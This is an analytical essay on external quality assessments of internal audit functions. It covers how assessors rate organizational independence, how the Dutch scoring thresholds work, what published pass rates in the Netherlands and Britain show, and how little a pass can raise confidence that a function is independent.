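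The file review showed that assessors can detect changes to reports. About 80% of the 21 reports had changed significantly after the auditors agreed a draft with the managers concerned, often with a new overall rating, usually a lower one. The changes came from a quality unit inside the audit office, and the IIA thought them unusually frequent. It treated them as a problem of communication and training, since they frustrated both auditors and managers. Managers trying to soften the reports would probably have raised the ratings. The assessors could see the changes only because the office had kept the field team's drafts, and they could not have seen a finding that the team dropped before drafting.

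### UN Women: a similar structure, a warmer report

Five months later, IIA Quality Services assessed internal audit at UN Women, the UN body for gender equality, entirely remotely. The IIA's *Quality Assessment Report* (2023) gives conclusions as of 23 January 2023, and this function also received the top rating on every standard.

UN Women's Executive Director, its chief executive, approved the internal audit charter, the audit plan and the resources, with advice from an oversight committee. The assessors had questioned similar arrangements at UNDP, but at UN Women they listed the charter arrangements among the function's successful practices and found that the reporting relationships supported independence. According to the report, the Executive Director approved resources under authority delegated by the Executive Board, which may be why the assessors accepted a chief executive in the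 board's role. Yet a maturity scale at the back of the same report lists functional reporting to someone other than the board as a sign of an ineffective function.

Part of the difference between the two reports probably came from what each team chose to discuss, but an outsider comparing them could easily conclude that UN Women's auditors were more independent. The teams may have had good reasons for their choices, and UN Women's oversight committee may have been stronger in practice. The UN Women report warns that others "could evaluate the results differently and draw different conclusions."

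The assessors interviewed the current and former chairs of the oversight committee, the head of the Executive Board's secretariat, three senior managers, an external auditor and two leaders of the audit service. The list of interviewees does not include the Executive Director, who approved the charter and the plan. The chief audit executive was not present at the interviews, which was a sensible precaution.

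In confidential surveys, managers and other stakeholders gave an average of 3.65 out of 4 to the statement that internal audit's place in the organization ensured its independence. The average across all organizations that had taken the survey since 2013 was 3.56. The group averages imply that about 17 people answered, so if one of them had chosen "disagree" instead of "strongly agree", the average would have fallen by more than the difference between the two figures. Senior managers at headquarters gave an average of 4.00 and less senior managers there 3.17, a gap that seems more worth asking about than the overall average.

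The audit staff were in the best position to know about interference, but their survey had no question about whether anyone had pressed them to drop an audit or change a finding. Its questions covered access to records, conflict-of-interest policies and conformance with the code of ethics. Only about five staff responded, besides the chief audit executive, so a complaint might have been easy to trace. The report's summary of comments includes only themes that more than one stakeholder raised. This excludes personal grievances, but it would also exclude a lone whistleblower's complaint, unless the assessors took the matter up elsewhere.

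Two findings show the method's strengths. The chief audit executive also ran UN Women's evaluation work and so could not audit it independently. The assessors checked that the charters described both this conflict and the safeguards. They also found that internal audit examined some high-risk areas less often than the risks warranted, which they attributed to limited resources. They suggested telling the oversight committee and the Executive Director which high-risk subjects the plan left out. Comparing risks with audit coverage in this way could also reveal an audit that management had discouraged, if the assessor asked why each subject was missing.

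### A shared audit service under the new Standards

Deciding who counts as the board is a different kind of problem when one provider serves several organizations. The Southern Internal Audit Partnership, which audits English local authorities, was assessed between September and December 2025. Rushmoor Borough Council's *SIAP External Quality Assessment Outcome Report* describes the scope as comprehensive, including conformance with the current Standards as they apply in the UK public sector. The council quotes a version of Standard 8.4 in which the audit committee takes the board's place.

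Each client council has its own audit committee, however, and these committees may range from questioning the auditors closely to approving whatever they receive. As with MIAA, the provider's result is not enough to show that internal audit is independent at a particular client. Rushmoor's councillors would also need local evidence, starting with the charter that applies to their council and whether their committee ever meets the chief internal auditor without managers present.

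## How findings become a rating

Assessors score each of the 52 standards, then combine the scores into ratings for the 15 principles and for the internal audit function as a whole. The overall rating determines whether the function passes, and it is often the only rating an outsider sees. A function can pass even if the assessor finds that it falls short on organizational independence.

### The four scores and the intent test

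The IIA's manual suggests four scores for a standard: full conformance, general conformance, partial conformance and nonconformance. It uses the same four levels for principles and the overall result, but with "achievement" in place of "conformance". According to the definitions reprinted in the IIA's report on Edmonton's city auditor, a function fully conforms if it meets every requirement of the standard and achieves its intent. It generally conforms if it falls short on at least one requirement but still achieves the intent. It partially conforms if the impact of a shortfall is "significant enough" to rate it as partially conforming, and the definition of nonconformance has the same form. These last two definitions are circular, so they don't help an assessor who is unsure which to choose.

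IIA Netherlands draws a more useful distinction between the two lower scores. Both mean that the function has missed the intent, but the score is partial if the corrections needed are relatively small.

The chief audit executive, for example, must confirm internal audit's independence to the board every year. If they forgot the formal confirmation but the minutes record a thorough discussion of independence, the function has arguably met the requirement's intent, and a rating of general conformance fits. If the board heard nothing, the function has missed the intent, but a letter and a yearly reminder would fix the problem, so the rating is probably partial conformance. If the board heard nothing because the chief financial officer controls what reaches it, the company has much more to fix.

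The manual's definitions refer to the standard's intent, but some assessors take "intent" to mean the auditors' intentions. CLA's *The Global Internal Audit Standards* (2025), from an accounting firm that sells assessments, describes the test as whether a function has shown that it intends to conform when limited resources make full conformance difficult. It adds that verbal evidence could be enough for a general rating. The difference matters for independence because a board may plan to give internal audit a direct reporting line but not yet have done so. IIA Netherlands gives no credit for plans, so a function still working on a correction can get at most a partial score for the standard.

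The intent test also applies to functions that use a substitute for a requirement. The IIA's *What happens if an organization does not conform with the new Standards* leaves it to the external assessor to judge whether the substitute is sufficient. *GIAS-implementatie* (Hartog and Verbraak-Kolevska, 2026), a presentation to Dutch auditors, quotes the argument that a function meets the requirements because its charter describes the limits on its independence. Such disclosure can count toward conformance, but it only informs the board of those limits. An assessor who gives a rating of general conformance on that basis should be able to explain how the safeguards make up for the limits.

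### From 52 scores to one

In Edmonton, the assessors gave 41 standards full conformance and 11 general conformance. A principle is fully achieved only if the internal audit function fully conforms with every standard under it, so the 11 lower scores reduced five principles to general achievement. The overall result was also general achievement. Standard 7.1, on organizational independence, was one of the 41 with full conformance.

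The report's only recommendation, about making the audit plan clearer to the city's executives, cites three of the 11 standards. The report gives no reason for its ratings on the other eight, which include Standard 2.3, on disclosing impairments to objectivity. An outsider interested in independence therefore can't tell from the report what was missing under that standard.

Anyone with the full scorecard can at least check whether the scores are consistent. In Ontario, the City of Windsor Auditor General's *2025 Quality Assurance Review* (2026) rated the principle on board oversight as fully achieved despite a partial score on its standard on resources, which the manual's definition doesn't allow. The review was a self-assessment that no outsider had validated. Correcting the mistake probably wouldn't have changed the overall rating of general achievement. The review also left all three principles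 on the audit work itself unrated.

### Two meanings of "generally conforms"

On the old three-grade scale, a function could get the top overall grade, "generally conforms", even if it only partially conformed with some standards. In 2023, an IIA team gave this grade to the internal audit function of Orange County, California, calling it "the highest level of conformance possible", although the function had only partially conformed with Standard 2300, on performing audits (IIA, 2023).

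The new top grade, full achievement, allows no such exceptions. As IIA-Australia explains, a function gets it only if it fully conforms with all 52 standards and fully achieves every principle and the purpose of internal auditing. The second grade, general achievement, now allows some partial scores. A function rated "generally conforms" under the old system might therefore have earned either of today's top two ratings.

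The manual only suggests the new scale, and some assessors still use three grades with the current Standards. CIPFA's highest grade is still "generally conforms", which it gave to the English audit provider MIAA, according to MIAA's *Internal Audit External Quality Assessment Outcome*. "Generally conforms" is also still the highest grade for the Illinois State Internal Audit Advisory Board, which accepts assessments of state agencies. The sample scorecard in the board's *Detailed Test Matrix* has this grade overall despite six partial scores and a nonconformance on evaluating audit findings. The sample doesn't describe a real agency, but it suggests what the board considers compatible with its top grade.

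CIPFA also gave its top grade to internal audit at Rotherham, in northern England, in January 2026. Rotherham Metropolitan Borough Council's *External Quality Assessment of Conformance to the Global Internal Audit Standards* shows that the function conformed with 49 of the 52 standards and received partial scores on the other three, including Standard 7.1. The head of internal audit was responsible for the council's anti-fraud policy, served as one of its whistleblowing officers and had investigated some of the cases. The assessor thought the audit team's heavy involvement "compromises its ability to give independent assurance on the matters under review".

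CIPFA marked this as a high-priority problem, which it defines as a significant issue of nonconformance. It defines its top overall grade as conformance "with only minor deviations". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Edmonton and Rotherham could both tell the public that they generally conform, although Edmonton fully conformed on organizational independence and Rotherham did not.

Some assessments add a maturity rating, which measures how advanced a function is, for instance in its use of technology, rather than whether it meets the Standards. *Why Maturity Assessments Add Value to External Quality Assessments*, by Kahl and Woller, describes a five-level scale on which a function with general achievement on every principle could be rated anywhere from "partially effective" to "sustainable".

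### The Dutch thresholds

IIA Netherlands has put numbers on the steps that the manual leaves to judgment. Assessors score each requirement, and the number of low scores determines the rating for the standard, then the principle, then the whole function. Standards, like requirements, can be critical, and then a low score carries up to the next level. At the top, assessors count principles:

| Overall result | Principles 1–12 | Principles 13–15 | All 15 principles |
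|---|---|---|---|
| Full achievement | All full | All full | All full |
| General achievement | At most 1 partial | At most 1 not achieved, with none partial | At most 2 partial, with none not achieved |
| Partial achievement | At most 2 partial, with none not achieved | At most 2 partial, or 1 not achieved and 1 partial | At most 3 partial |
| Nonachievement | 1 or more not achieved | 3 partial, or 2 or more not achieved | 4 or more partial |

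Principles 13 to 15, which cover the audits themselves, count for less than the others. A function could fail Principle 14, on gathering evidence and evaluating findings, and still pass if it met all the other requirements.

Suppose the chief audit executive reports directly to the audit committee on most matters, but the chief financial officer has to approve anything about the audit budget before it reaches the committee. The assessor scores the direct reporting relationship as partial and everything else as full. The reporting requirement is critical, so Standard 7.1 becomes partial. Standard 7.1 is also critical, so Principle 7, on independent positioning, becomes partially achieved. One of the first 12 principles may be partially achieved, so the overall result is general achievement.

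An internal audit function can pass the assessment, and may then say that it conforms with the Standards, even with a partial score on Standard 7.1, which covers organizational independence. IIA Netherlands defines a partial score as meaning that the function has not achieved the intent of the standard. An overall pass therefore can't establish that internal audit is independent. The reader also needs the score for Standard 7.1 and, if it is not a full score, the reason.

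The example only works if the weakness doesn't lower the scores under Principle 6, on the board's authorization of internal audit:

- Standard 6.1 deals with the function's mandate. A weak reporting line need not affect it if the board has approved the charter and the mandate in it.
- Standard 6.2 deals with the charter, which must describe the reporting relationships. This requirement is critical, and so is the standard. If the description is incomplete, Standard 6.2 and Principle 6 both become partial. That makes two partially achieved principles among the first 12, and the function fails with partial achievement.
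- Standard 6.3 includes the board's direct communication with the chief audit executive and its specification of a suitable reporting level. Neither is critical. Even if both were partial, Principle 6 would still be generally achieved and the function would pass.

The result may therefore depend on how well the company drafted its charter. A company that accurately describes a poor reporting line in its charter could pass while a company with a vague charter fails, even if their auditors have the same access to the board.

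### Gaps in the rules

The Dutch rules are less clear when a critical requirement is not met at all. Under the general rule, one nonconformance on a critical requirement makes the whole standard nonconforming. But the specific rule for Standard 7.1 reserves nonconformance for functions with low scores on more than three critical requirements. One outright failure falls into none of the bands for 7.1, and the nearest fit is partial. The choice of rule makes a large difference:

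| Finding, with everything else full | Rule applied | Standard 7.1 | Principle 7 | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct reporting to the board | General rule | Nonconformance | Not achieved | Nonachievement |
| No direct reporting to the board | Specific rule for 7.1 | Partial | Partial | General achievement |
| Three critical requirements failed | General rule | Nonconformance | Not achieved | Nonachievement |
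| Three critical requirements failed | Specific rule for 7.1 | Partial | Partial | General achievement |

Under the specific rule, internal audit could pass even if it had no direct reporting relationship with the board, management refused to recognize that it should have one, and the function sat too low in the organization to work without interference. In practice, such a company would probably also have a defective charter and fail for that reason.

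IIA Netherlands presumably didn't intend this. Under the general rule, and for Standards 6.1 to 6.3, one failed critical requirement is enough for nonconformance, and a sensible assessor would treat 7.1 the same way. But the rule for Principle 7 also sets the threshold at "more than 3" critical requirements, which makes a simple typing error less likely.

Partial scores on two or three critical requirements of Standard 7.1 also don't fit any of its bands, but under the general rule the rating is clearly partial. The overall table has another gap, because three partially achieved principles among the first 12, with none elsewhere, are too many for partial achievement and too few for nonachievement. That gap matters less, since the function fails either way.

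These rules were the first version for the current Standards, and TKT planned to improve them as assessors gained experience. In June 2026, Hartog and Verbraak-Kolevska counted only 18 assessments under those Standards.

### Room for judgment

The overall rating is calculated from scores for the requirements. IIA Netherlands gives no guidance on how to assign these scores because it considers the requirements generally clear enough. But assessors still have to judge whether direct reporting is "partial" or "nonconforming", and under the general rule that can be the difference between a pass and the lowest overall result.

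Assessors also have to decide which body counts as the board. Large Dutch companies often have an executive board that runs the company and a supervisory board that oversees it. IIA Netherlands interprets "senior management and the board" as covering both boards and the audit committee, and accepts that the division of roles among them is open to discussion. If an assessor counts the executive board as the board, internal audit could report to the company's top managers and still appear to report to its overseers.

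Under the rules on objectivity, an assessor may give nonconformance on Standard 2.1 if an auditor appeared biased in one situation. One nonconformance means that Principle 2 is not achieved, which is enough to fail the function. If the rules are read literally, one apparently biased auditor could hurt the result more than a compromised reporting line to the board. The rules also allow general conformance when the chief audit executive has corrected the problem, and assessors may be quick to give that rating when the alternative is failing the whole function.

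Assessors must consider the context instead of simply adding up the scores. The overall table is "apply or explain", so they may depart from it if they give TKT their reasons. They can put the reasons in a separate document, so someone who has only the report may not know that the assessor overrode the table. According to IIA Nederland, some assessors did not explain in the report why they had departed from the earlier minimum number of audit files.

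The IIA's definitions leave even more to the assessor because they contain no thresholds. An IIA help page (2024) describes the overall result as a conclusion and says that falling short of general conformance on one standard would not necessarily lower it. The definitions would therefore allow an assessor who considered independence indispensable to fail a function over Standard 7.1 alone, and another assessor to pass the same function.

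Rotherham's scores could lead to a pass or a fail, depending on how they are combined. CIPFA rated two of the first 12 principles, Principle 5 (on confidentiality) and Principle 7, as partial. Under the Dutch table, two partial ratings would mean partial achievement, and Rotherham would fail. But CIPFA rated Principle 5 as partial because of a single standard, and the Dutch rules allow one partial standard for that principle. A Dutch assessor starting from CIPFA's scores for the standards would rate Principle 5 as generally achieved, and Rotherham would pass.

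CIPFA gave Rotherham council two different overall ratings based on the same pair of scores. It assessed the council against Principle 7 and against the counterpart in its own governance code. Under both, the council partially conformed on organizational independence and generally conformed on the chief audit executive's qualifications. CIPFA's summary rates Principle 7 as "partially conforms" but the code's principle, "Positioning Internal Audit Independently", as "generally conforms".

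## How often functions pass and what a pass adds

Most internal audit functions that have an external assessment pass it. The pass rates below, from the professional institutes in the Netherlands and Britain, all predate the current Standards.

| Assessments | Number | Overall passes | Conformance on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2018 | 35 | 32 (91%) | 34 of 35 |
| Netherlands, 2019–20 | 44 | 41 (93%) | 43 of 44 |
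| Britain, 2016–17 | 23 | 15 (65% or 75%) | not given |
| Britain, 2018–19 | at most 26 | 82% | 84%, including the charter |

A high pass rate limits what an outsider can learn from a single pass. If almost every function passes, either almost every function is independent or many functions pass without being independent.

### The Dutch results

*Lessons Learned from External Quality Assessments 2018* (Hartog, 2019) covers 35 regular assessments and excludes two follow-up reviews and two assessments done abroad. Three functions failed, each with four or fewer staff, and one of them later passed a follow-up review. *Lessons Learned from External Quality Assessments 2019-2020* (Hartog, 2021) reports that 41 of 44 functions passed. The other three got "partially conforms", an overall grade that IIA Nederland introduced in May 2019, so the failure rates for the two periods are not strictly comparable.

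The old Standard 1100 covered independence and objectivity together. Hartog writes that the positioning of every function guaranteed its independence, but the charts in both reports show one function in each period that did not fully conform to this standard. The 2019–20 exception also appears in the breakdowns by year, size and sector, so it is not a misprint in a single chart. These breakdowns show that the function belonged to a non-profit organization with more than four auditors and was assessed in 2019. Hartog doesn't explain the shortfall. It may have concerned objectivity rather than the function's position in the organization, which would reconcile the chart with the text, but 43 of 44 is the safer figure.

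The 2018 breakdown by size shows that the overall result did not separate the functions that conformed on independence (Standard 1100) from the one that did not. All 17 small functions conformed on Standard 1100, including the three that failed overall, so those three must have failed for other reasons. The function that fell short on Standard 1100 was one of the larger ones, all of which passed overall.

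Dutch assessors readily gave low scores on other subjects. In 2019–20, 16 of the 44 functions fell short on the standard about auditing risk management, and 16 on the one about analyzing and evaluating evidence. Perhaps Dutch functions really do have sounder reporting lines than audit files. Hartog points out that the country's corporate governance code and other regulations more or less require companies to have internal audit, which leads to requirements on its position. But a missing working paper is also much easier to spot than a chief financial officer's influence, and we can't tell from the pass rate which explanation matters more.

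The published pass rate also covers only 44 functions, about half the number of completed assessments due in 2019 or 2020, which IIA Nederland put at 81 in its review of 2023. The 81 may include reassessments and assessments that finished too late for Hartog's analysis, so the difference is not evidence of hidden failures. IIA Nederland also analyzed newer results in 2023 but had not published them at the time of the review.

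### British figures that don't add up

The Chartered IIA reported 23 reviews in 2016/17, of which 15 resulted in general conformance, four in partial conformance and one in nonconformance. The institute doesn't account for the other three. Of the 20 functions with a stated result, 75% therefore passed, or 65% of all 23 if none of the other three did.

The institute nevertheless concluded that 98% of the functions it saw were "achieving high or good levels of performance". If partial conformance counts as good, the figure is 19 of 20, or 95%. Even if all three missing functions had done well, it would be 22 of 23, or 96%. The institute describes the remaining 2% as functions with ten or more low scores out of 56, but 2% of 23 is less than half a function. The institute may have confused a percentage of scores with a percentage of functions.

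Its comparison with the previous year has a similar problem. A rise of 13 percentage points to 98% implies that 15% of functions were in difficulty the year before, but the stated 23-point improvement in nonconformance implies 25%. The counts are more believable than any of these percentages.

The Chartered IIA's *Internal audit performance* gives an overall pass rate of 82% for 2018–19 but no count of passes. The institute did 26 reviews that year, including a small number of readiness assessments, assisted self-assessments and follow-ups. No whole number of passes out of 26 rounds to 82%, but 18 out of 22 does, which suggests that the institute left four reviews out of the calculation.

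Conformance on what the institute calls positioning was 84%, down 7 points from the year before. No group of 26 or fewer functions could produce both 82% and 84%, so the positioning figure is probably an average over several standards. Positioning also covers the charter, and the problems the institute mentions were mostly charters that needed updating. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 16% of British internal auditors lack independence.

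The IIA's own assessment business published less. Its *Top 5 Challenges with Standards Conformance* states that most of its assessments end in general conformance and lists the five standards with the lowest conformance in 2018. The lowest was the requirement to have an external assessment, which 67% of functions met. A function could evidently miss that requirement and still pass once it was assessed. No independence standard is on the list, and the fifth-lowest standard had 79% conformance, so at least 79% of functions conformed to each independence standard.

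### Results under the 2024 Standards

Assessments under the current Standards have produced themes and surveys but hardly any results. Kahl describes good practices and common improvements from the IIA's assessments up to June 2025 but gives no pass rate. Even a pass rate for the 18 Dutch assessments counted by June 2026 would mean little, because the sample is so small. If nine in ten functions passed, about two would fail, and one failure more or fewer would change the rate by almost six percentage points.

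The IIA's *State of the Standards* survey, run with the accounting firm Deloitte, covers how functions are implementing the standards, including the essential conditions for boards and senior management. It was open until the end of June 2026 (Chartered IIA, *Research Blog*, 2026), and the IIA scheduled a webinar on early findings for 3 September. The survey should show how many functions believe they conform, but not how many would pass an external assessment.

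In the Chartered IIA's 2024 survey, *Internal Audit Benchmarking*, 75% of 216 British and Irish respondents reported that their function conformed with more than 90% of the old standards. Only 60% already met the new standards or expected to by the day they took effect, and 21% expected to miss that date. The pass rate may therefore fall at first, although many functions will have years to catch up before their next assessment.

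### How many functions are never assessed

Pass rates leave out every function that has had no assessment. Three surveys give a rough idea of how many there are:

- In early 2015, 39% of 9,229 respondents reported that their department had an external assessment at least every five years. O’Loughlin and Swauger, in *Internal Audit Quality Assurance and Improvement*, put the share at 51% in Europe and 26% in Latin America and the Caribbean.
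- In 2021 the IIA asked 1,217 auditors whose functions did not conform with the old rules on quality programs what was missing, and 75% named the external assessment. That is about 29% of the 3,186 people who had answered the question on conformance.
- In 2024, 66% of respondents in Britain and Ireland reported an assessment within the past five years and 21% reported none, according to Madaser (2025), in *Internal Audit Benchmarking*. Most of the rest had one under way or planned.

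These figures do not show that assessments became more common, because the surveys used different questions and respondents. In 2021, for example, the IIA did not ask the follow-up question of auditors who believed they conformed, and a function less than five years old may conform without ever having been assessed. Madaser reports 216 respondents, but the percentages fit a group of 86, which is the number of chief audit executives and audit committee members in the survey. They were probably the only people asked.

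Small functions are the least likely to have an assessment. Among those with ten or fewer staff in the 2024 survey, 27% had gone without one for five years. All functions with more than 50 staff had been assessed, though there were probably only seven of them, judging by the percentages.

The true share of functions without an assessment is probably higher than in any of the recent surveys. The institutes recruited respondents largely through their own memberships and mailing lists, which are unlikely to include companies that have never heard of the Standards. Boards may also be unaware that their function does not conform, since O'Loughlin and Swauger found that many chief audit executives who did not conform with the rules on quality programs had not told their audit committees.

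### Who stays away and who prepares

Leaving out functions without an assessment could skew the pass rate, because a chief audit executive who expects to fail has an obvious reason to delay. Of 46 Dutch assessments due in 2022, assessors had completed 33 by the end of October 2023, according to IIA Nederland. It expected functions to put off their first assessment under the new Standards until the second half of 2025, when assessors might not have enough capacity.

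A delayed assessment is weak evidence about any particular function, because a team of three may just be busy. Some functions also had a reason to hurry, because they could be assessed early under the old rules. There is little sign that many did so through the Dutch institute, whose income from quality assessments fell from about €397,000 in 2023 to €239,000 in 2024, though other assessors may have been busier.

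Functions that do go ahead often correct their faults first, sometimes after a trial assessment. This raises the pass rate, but lasting corrections are also one of the main benefits of assessments. The pass rate is misleading when people apply it to functions that have not prepared.

Functions that fail can also correct their faults and then pass, as in both of the Dutch follow-up reviews in 2018. An outsider who looks at a company three years later may see only that its internal audit function conforms. The share of assessed functions that can show a pass is therefore higher than the share that passed the first time.

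### The most a pass can add

Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance (the prior) that a company's internal audit function is independent, and then learns that the function conformed on the independence standard. The outsider wants to know how far this result should raise the prior.

Of 440 functions, 430 would pass and ten would fail at the Dutch rate of 43 in 44. With a prior of 80%, 352 of the 440 are independent and 88 are not. In the best case, all ten failures are among the 88, so 352 of the 430 passes, or 81.9%, belong to independent functions. A pass therefore raises the probability that a function is independent by less than two percentage points.

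The general rule follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(independent | pass) = P(independent and pass) / P(pass) ≤ P(independent) / P(pass)

The inequality holds because functions that are independent and pass can't outnumber functions that are independent. The ceiling is therefore the prior divided by the pass rate, capped at 100%. This ceiling requires no assumption about how good the assessors are.

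In the example, 78 of the 88 functions that were not independent also passed. Anyone who accepts both the Dutch pass rate and the assumption that 80% of functions are independent must conclude that assessors pass at least 89% of the functions that are not. Someone who trusts the assessors can instead reject the 80% figure and believe that about 98% of functions are independent. But then the outsider should have been almost certain that a function was independent before seeing its result, so the pass still adds very little.

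| Pass rate | Ceiling with a 50% prior | With an 80% prior | With a 90% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 of 44 (Dutch independence score, 2019–20) | 51% | 82% | 92% |
| 41 of 44 (Dutch overall result, 2019–20) | 54% | 86% | 97% |
| 82% (British overall result, 2018–19) | 61% | 98% | 100% |
| 15 of 20 (British overall result, 2016–17) | 67% | 100% | 100% |

The lower rows use overall results, so they may overstate how strongly a British pass indicates independence. An overall pass raises the probability of independence to its ceiling only if every function that fails lacks independence, and functions fail for many other reasons. In the Dutch results for 2018, all three functions that failed had conformed on independence. If 28 of the 35 functions were independent, including those three, then 25 of the 32 that passed were independent, and an overall pass would have lowered the probability of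 independence from 80% to 78%.

The 80% prior is a guess, though surveys offer some guidance. In 2021, almost three in four chief audit executives worldwide told the IIA that they reported functionally to an audit committee or board. In Britain and Ireland in 2024, Madaser found that 90% reported to the audit committee. A good reporting line does not guarantee independence, so 80% may be too high when the outsider knows nothing else about the function.

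The pass rate is uncertain too, because only one of the 44 functions scored low. By the usual statistical standard, that result is compatible with a long-run failure rate of up to about 12%. At that rate, a reader who was 80% confident that a function was independent could be at most 91% confident after it passed. That gain of 11 points assumes that assessors never fail an independent function.

The calculation also assumes that the prior and the pass rate both describe assessed functions as they are when the assessor arrives. This matters because assessed functions may differ from the rest. Suppose that 80 of 100 functions are independent and that 70 have an assessment, including 63 of the independent ones. Learning that a function was assessed raises the probability that it is independent from 80% to 90%. Learning that it passed raises this to 92% at most. Of the 30 functions without an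 assessment, only 17, or 57%, are independent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the absence of an assessment could be more informative than a pass.

Preparation can raise the prior just as selection does, but by making more functions independent. If the prospect of an assessment leads half of the functions that lack independence to acquire it, the prior rises from 80% to 90% before the assessor starts work, and a pass again raises it to no more than 92%. The requirement to be assessed has then done considerable good, even though an outsider learns almost nothing new from the result. Someone judging a single company doesn't need to know whether selection or preparation produced the 90%, but anyone considering making assessments compulsory does, because compulsion would bring in the functions that now stay away and would improve them only if preparation works.

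The ceiling applies to an outsider who knows only that the function passed. The assessor's full report can raise or lower the probability much more. For example, it might describe an occasion when the chief audit executive took a finding to the board over the chief executive's objections.

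## How accurate the ratings are

A pass can raise an outsider's confidence in an internal audit function's independence only up to a limit, however good the assessor was. How close it comes to that limit depends on how accurate the ratings are. Accurate ratings are both consistent and valid. They are consistent if two competent assessors would give the same function the same score. They are valid if they reflect what the reader cares about, meaning that functions with a pass resist pressure and find problems more often than functions without one.

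Consistent ratings can still be invalid. If every assessor relies on the charter, they will all rate a function with an excellent charter as independent, even if the chief financial officer rewrites its reports.

### Would two assessors agree?

The direct way to test consistency is to have two teams assess the same audit function at about the same time, without seeing each other's scores. Comparing successive assessments of one function is a poor substitute, because the staff, managers and rules may all have changed in five years. Comparing similar organizations is not much better. UNDP and UN Women got the same top rating but different advice about similar reporting arrangements, which shows that assessors differ in what they criticize, but not how often they would disagree about a pass.

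Even a direct test could mislead, because almost every function passes. Suppose two assessors rate the same 44 functions on independence and each fails one, the number that fell short in the Dutch results for 2019–20. If they fail different functions, they still agree on 42 of the 44, or 95%, without agreeing on any failure.

Two assessors who each picked one function to fail by drawing lots would do just as well. If both pass a share *p* of functions at random, the share on which they agree by chance is:

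P(agree by chance) = p² + (1 − p)²

With a pass rate of 43 in 44, this comes to 95.6%. With the British pass rate of 75% from 2016–17, it is 62.5%. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example it is about −0.02, but it would have been 1 if the two assessors had failed the same function. Because one function can change the result this much, a sample of 44 is far too small when the pass rate is this high. A more useful test would deliberately include many doubtful functions, or compare the assessors' scores on separate requirements, where low marks are more common than overall failures.

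### Do functions that pass perform better?

To test whether the ratings are accurate, a researcher needs an outcome that doesn't come from the assessor. Reported control weaknesses are one such outcome, but they are hard to interpret because good auditors find more of them, so a company with a poor internal audit function may report none.

Lin, Pizzini, Vargus and colleagues studied 214 companies in *The Role of the Internal Audit Function in the Disclosure of Material Weaknesses* (2011). Companies whose internal auditors built quality assurance into their fieldwork disclosed fewer serious weaknesses in financial controls, which suggests the checks helped. But companies whose internal and external auditors coordinated their work disclosed more, probably because the auditors found more.

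Independence seems to help only when the auditors are also competent. Abbott, Daugherty, Parker and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, found better financial reporting where internal audit had both qualities, but not where it had only one. Neither study compared functions that had passed an external assessment with functions that had failed. The studies suggest that the qualities assessors look for matter, but they don't show that assessors can recognize them.

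A comparison of passes and failures would need a very large sample. At the Dutch overall pass rate of 41 in 44, 410 of 440 functions would pass and 30 would fail. If a serious scandal followed within five years at 5% of the companies whose functions passed and at 15% of the others, companies in the failing group would have three times the risk, and the ratings would be valuable. But a researcher should expect only four or five scandals in that group. If the risk were 5% for everyone, four or more scandals would still occur there by chance about 6% of the time. At roughly 40 Dutch assessments a year, collecting the sample would take 11 years.

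Even a clear difference might have another cause. The three Dutch functions that failed in 2018 all had four or fewer staff, and companies with small audit departments may also have few managers and weak controls generally. The researcher would have to compare companies of similar size before treating the difference as evidence that the ratings are accurate.

### What peer review of accounting firms suggests

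The US accounting profession's peer review program is similar to external quality assessment and has been better tested. An outside accountant reads a sample of a firm's audits, normally every three years, and gives an opinion on the firm's quality control. As in external quality assessments, the firm pays a fellow professional to judge it.

Some evidence suggests that the ratings are accurate. *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that firms gained clients after clean opinions and lost them after critical ones. Clients evidently considered the opinions informative, though they could have been wrong. *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?* (Casterella, Jensen and Knechel, 2009) used a tougher test, comparing review findings with an insurer's records of malpractice claims. Firms with worse reviews were more likely to face a claim.

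The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced peer review of the firms that audit listed companies with inspections by a public body, but this did not obviously give clients better information. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that clients did not react to the inspection reports as they had to peer review opinions. One likely reason is that the public reports describe faulty audits but give the firm no overall grade.

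The American Institute of CPAs, which runs the peer review program, had specialists re-examine audits that peer reviewers had already read. The specialists found serious faults that the reviewers had missed. *Assessing the Quality of Employee Benefit Plan Audits* (US Department of Labor, 2015) found major deficiencies in 39% of a sample of 400 benefit-plan audits and concluded that peer review had not improved their quality.

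These results are compatible. Suppose 40 of 100 firms do poor work. Reviewers criticize ten of them and, unfairly, three of the 60 good firms. Of the 13 criticized firms, ten (77%) are poor, so criticism is a strong warning. But 30 of the 87 firms with clean opinions are also poor, so a clean opinion raises the chance that a firm is good only from 60% to 66%.

The same asymmetry probably applies to internal audit. A low rating deserves attention because the assessor had to find a problem and defend that finding to a paying client, whereas a pass may only mean that the assessor found nothing. Assessors probably miss even more than peer reviewers do, since pressure on auditors is harder to spot than a faulty file.

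### Why scandals make poor tests

Without a large follow-up study, people tend to judge assessments by famous failures, which can be very misleading. In the example with 440 functions, about 25 companies have a scandal, and about 20 of them (82%) have an internal audit function that passed. A list of those companies would look like proof that assessments are worthless, even though the risk of scandal was three times as high where the function failed. Most of the functions on the list passed simply because so many functions pass.

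Hindsight is a separate problem. Investigators who know which risk turned into a disaster can find the memo that mentioned it and ask why nobody acted, but at the time that memo was one of hundreds about risks that mostly came to nothing.

The cases of UNOPS and Wells Fargo show how internal audit can fail even when its structure looks respectable. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because nobody would have examined either audit function so closely if things had gone well.

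### UNOPS: top ratings before a critical review

The United Nations Office for Project Services (UNOPS) builds infrastructure and buys goods and services for other UN bodies and governments. It shares an Executive Board with UNDP. Its Internal Audit and Investigations Group audits the organization and investigates alleged misconduct.

Outside assessors gave the audit work of UNOPS's Internal Audit and Investigations Group the top rating at least twice. PricewaterhouseCoopers found in 2017 that it generally conformed with the IIA's standards, according to *Review of management and administration* (Roscher, 2018). An assessment completed in 2021 gave the same result, according to the *Annual report of the Internal Audit and Investigations Group* (UNOPS, 2024), which does not name the assessor or describe what they found on independence.

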